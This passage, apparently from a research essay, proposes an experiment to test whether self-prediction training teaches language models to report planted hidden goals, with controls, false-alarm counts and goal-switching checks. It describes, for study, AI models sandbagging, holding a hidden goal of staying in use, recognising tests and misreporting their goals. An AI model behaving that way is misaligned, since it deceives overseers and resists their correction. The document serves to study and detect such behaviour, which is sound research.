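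Sandbagging is a behavior, and researchers can confirm it by getting the model to perform better. To do the same calculation for a claim such as "I want to stay in use", they would need to know how often models make that claim with and without the motive. Measuring those rates requires models whose motives are already known.

### A test that would count

No experiment so far has combined the checks needed to show that self-prediction training teaches models to report their goals. A convincing test could begin with several hundred versions of one model. Some would have one of four kinds of goal, such as earning reward, staying in use, helping a particular company or protecting a particular group of people. Others would have the same habits without the goal, or would have had only ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers would teach the goals through rewards or example choices and leave out any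 text that names the goals, because a model could repeat such text without examining itself.

Before asking any model about its goal, researchers would put it in situations where the possible goals lead to different behaviour, and keep only the models that had clearly learned the intended goal. This would reduce the number of wrong labels but not eliminate them, because a model might recognise those situations as tests. Using several kinds of situation, some close to ordinary work, would reduce that risk.

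The self-prediction training would cover only properties of outputs, such as the second character of an answer, the option chosen or whether a file changed. No question would mention a goal or a reason. The prompts would avoid situations where a hidden goal affects what the model does, because the model could otherwise infer the goal from its training labels. The researchers would use two of the four families of goals to settle the wording of the questions and the grading, and keep the other two for the final test. A control group would get the same amount of training in the same format, but without predicting its own outputs.

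Another group could practise reporting goals from the first two families and then answer questions about the other two. If only this group did well, it would show that models can learn to report goals, but that practice at predicting their own outputs doesn't teach them to.

The researchers would also have to test a second model, a nearly identical copy without the hidden goal. They would train it on the same data about the first model and ask it what the first model's goal is. If the copy did equally well, the answer must have been available in the data or in general knowledge about AI systems. Blandfort and Pawar's control, a question about capable AI agents in general, would help to determine which of the two was the source.

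After the training, the researchers would repeat the separating situations, since the training might have weakened or changed the goal, and score each report against the new behaviour. They would then train the model towards a different goal, again using examples that never name the goal and without further practice in reporting. For example, a model whose goal was to stay in use might be trained to favour a company instead. If the model still reported the old goal, it would be repeating a memorised answer. A correct new report would be stronger evidence, particularly if suppressing the goal inside the network also changed the report.

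The models without hidden goals would show how often the method falsely reports one. The researchers would count false alarms per model, because of the problem with repeated responses. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1.7% of such models produce a false alarm, they would need to test about 175 and find no false alarms. That is a lot of models, but Shenoy and colleagues trained nearly four times as many for their adapters.

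If the models failed to report their goals, the result would be harder to interpret than a success, because they might know their goals and not say so. Blandfort and Pawar tried changing the incentives in their questions and still could not fully separate ignorance from misreporting. If a probe could identify the goals from the models' internal activity, that would show that the models at least had the information.

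Success would apply only to goals that researchers had planted, and a goal that develops during ordinary training may take a different form. Researchers could still test a report of such a goal by using it to make predictions. If a model reports that it wants to stay in use, they could predict that it will refuse the honest test and make other choices that its record doesn't already suggest. They could write these predictions down, have another model make predictions from the record alone, and then put the first model in those situations. If the predictions based on the report were more accurate, the report would contain something about the model's motives that nobody could have learned from its past behaviour.
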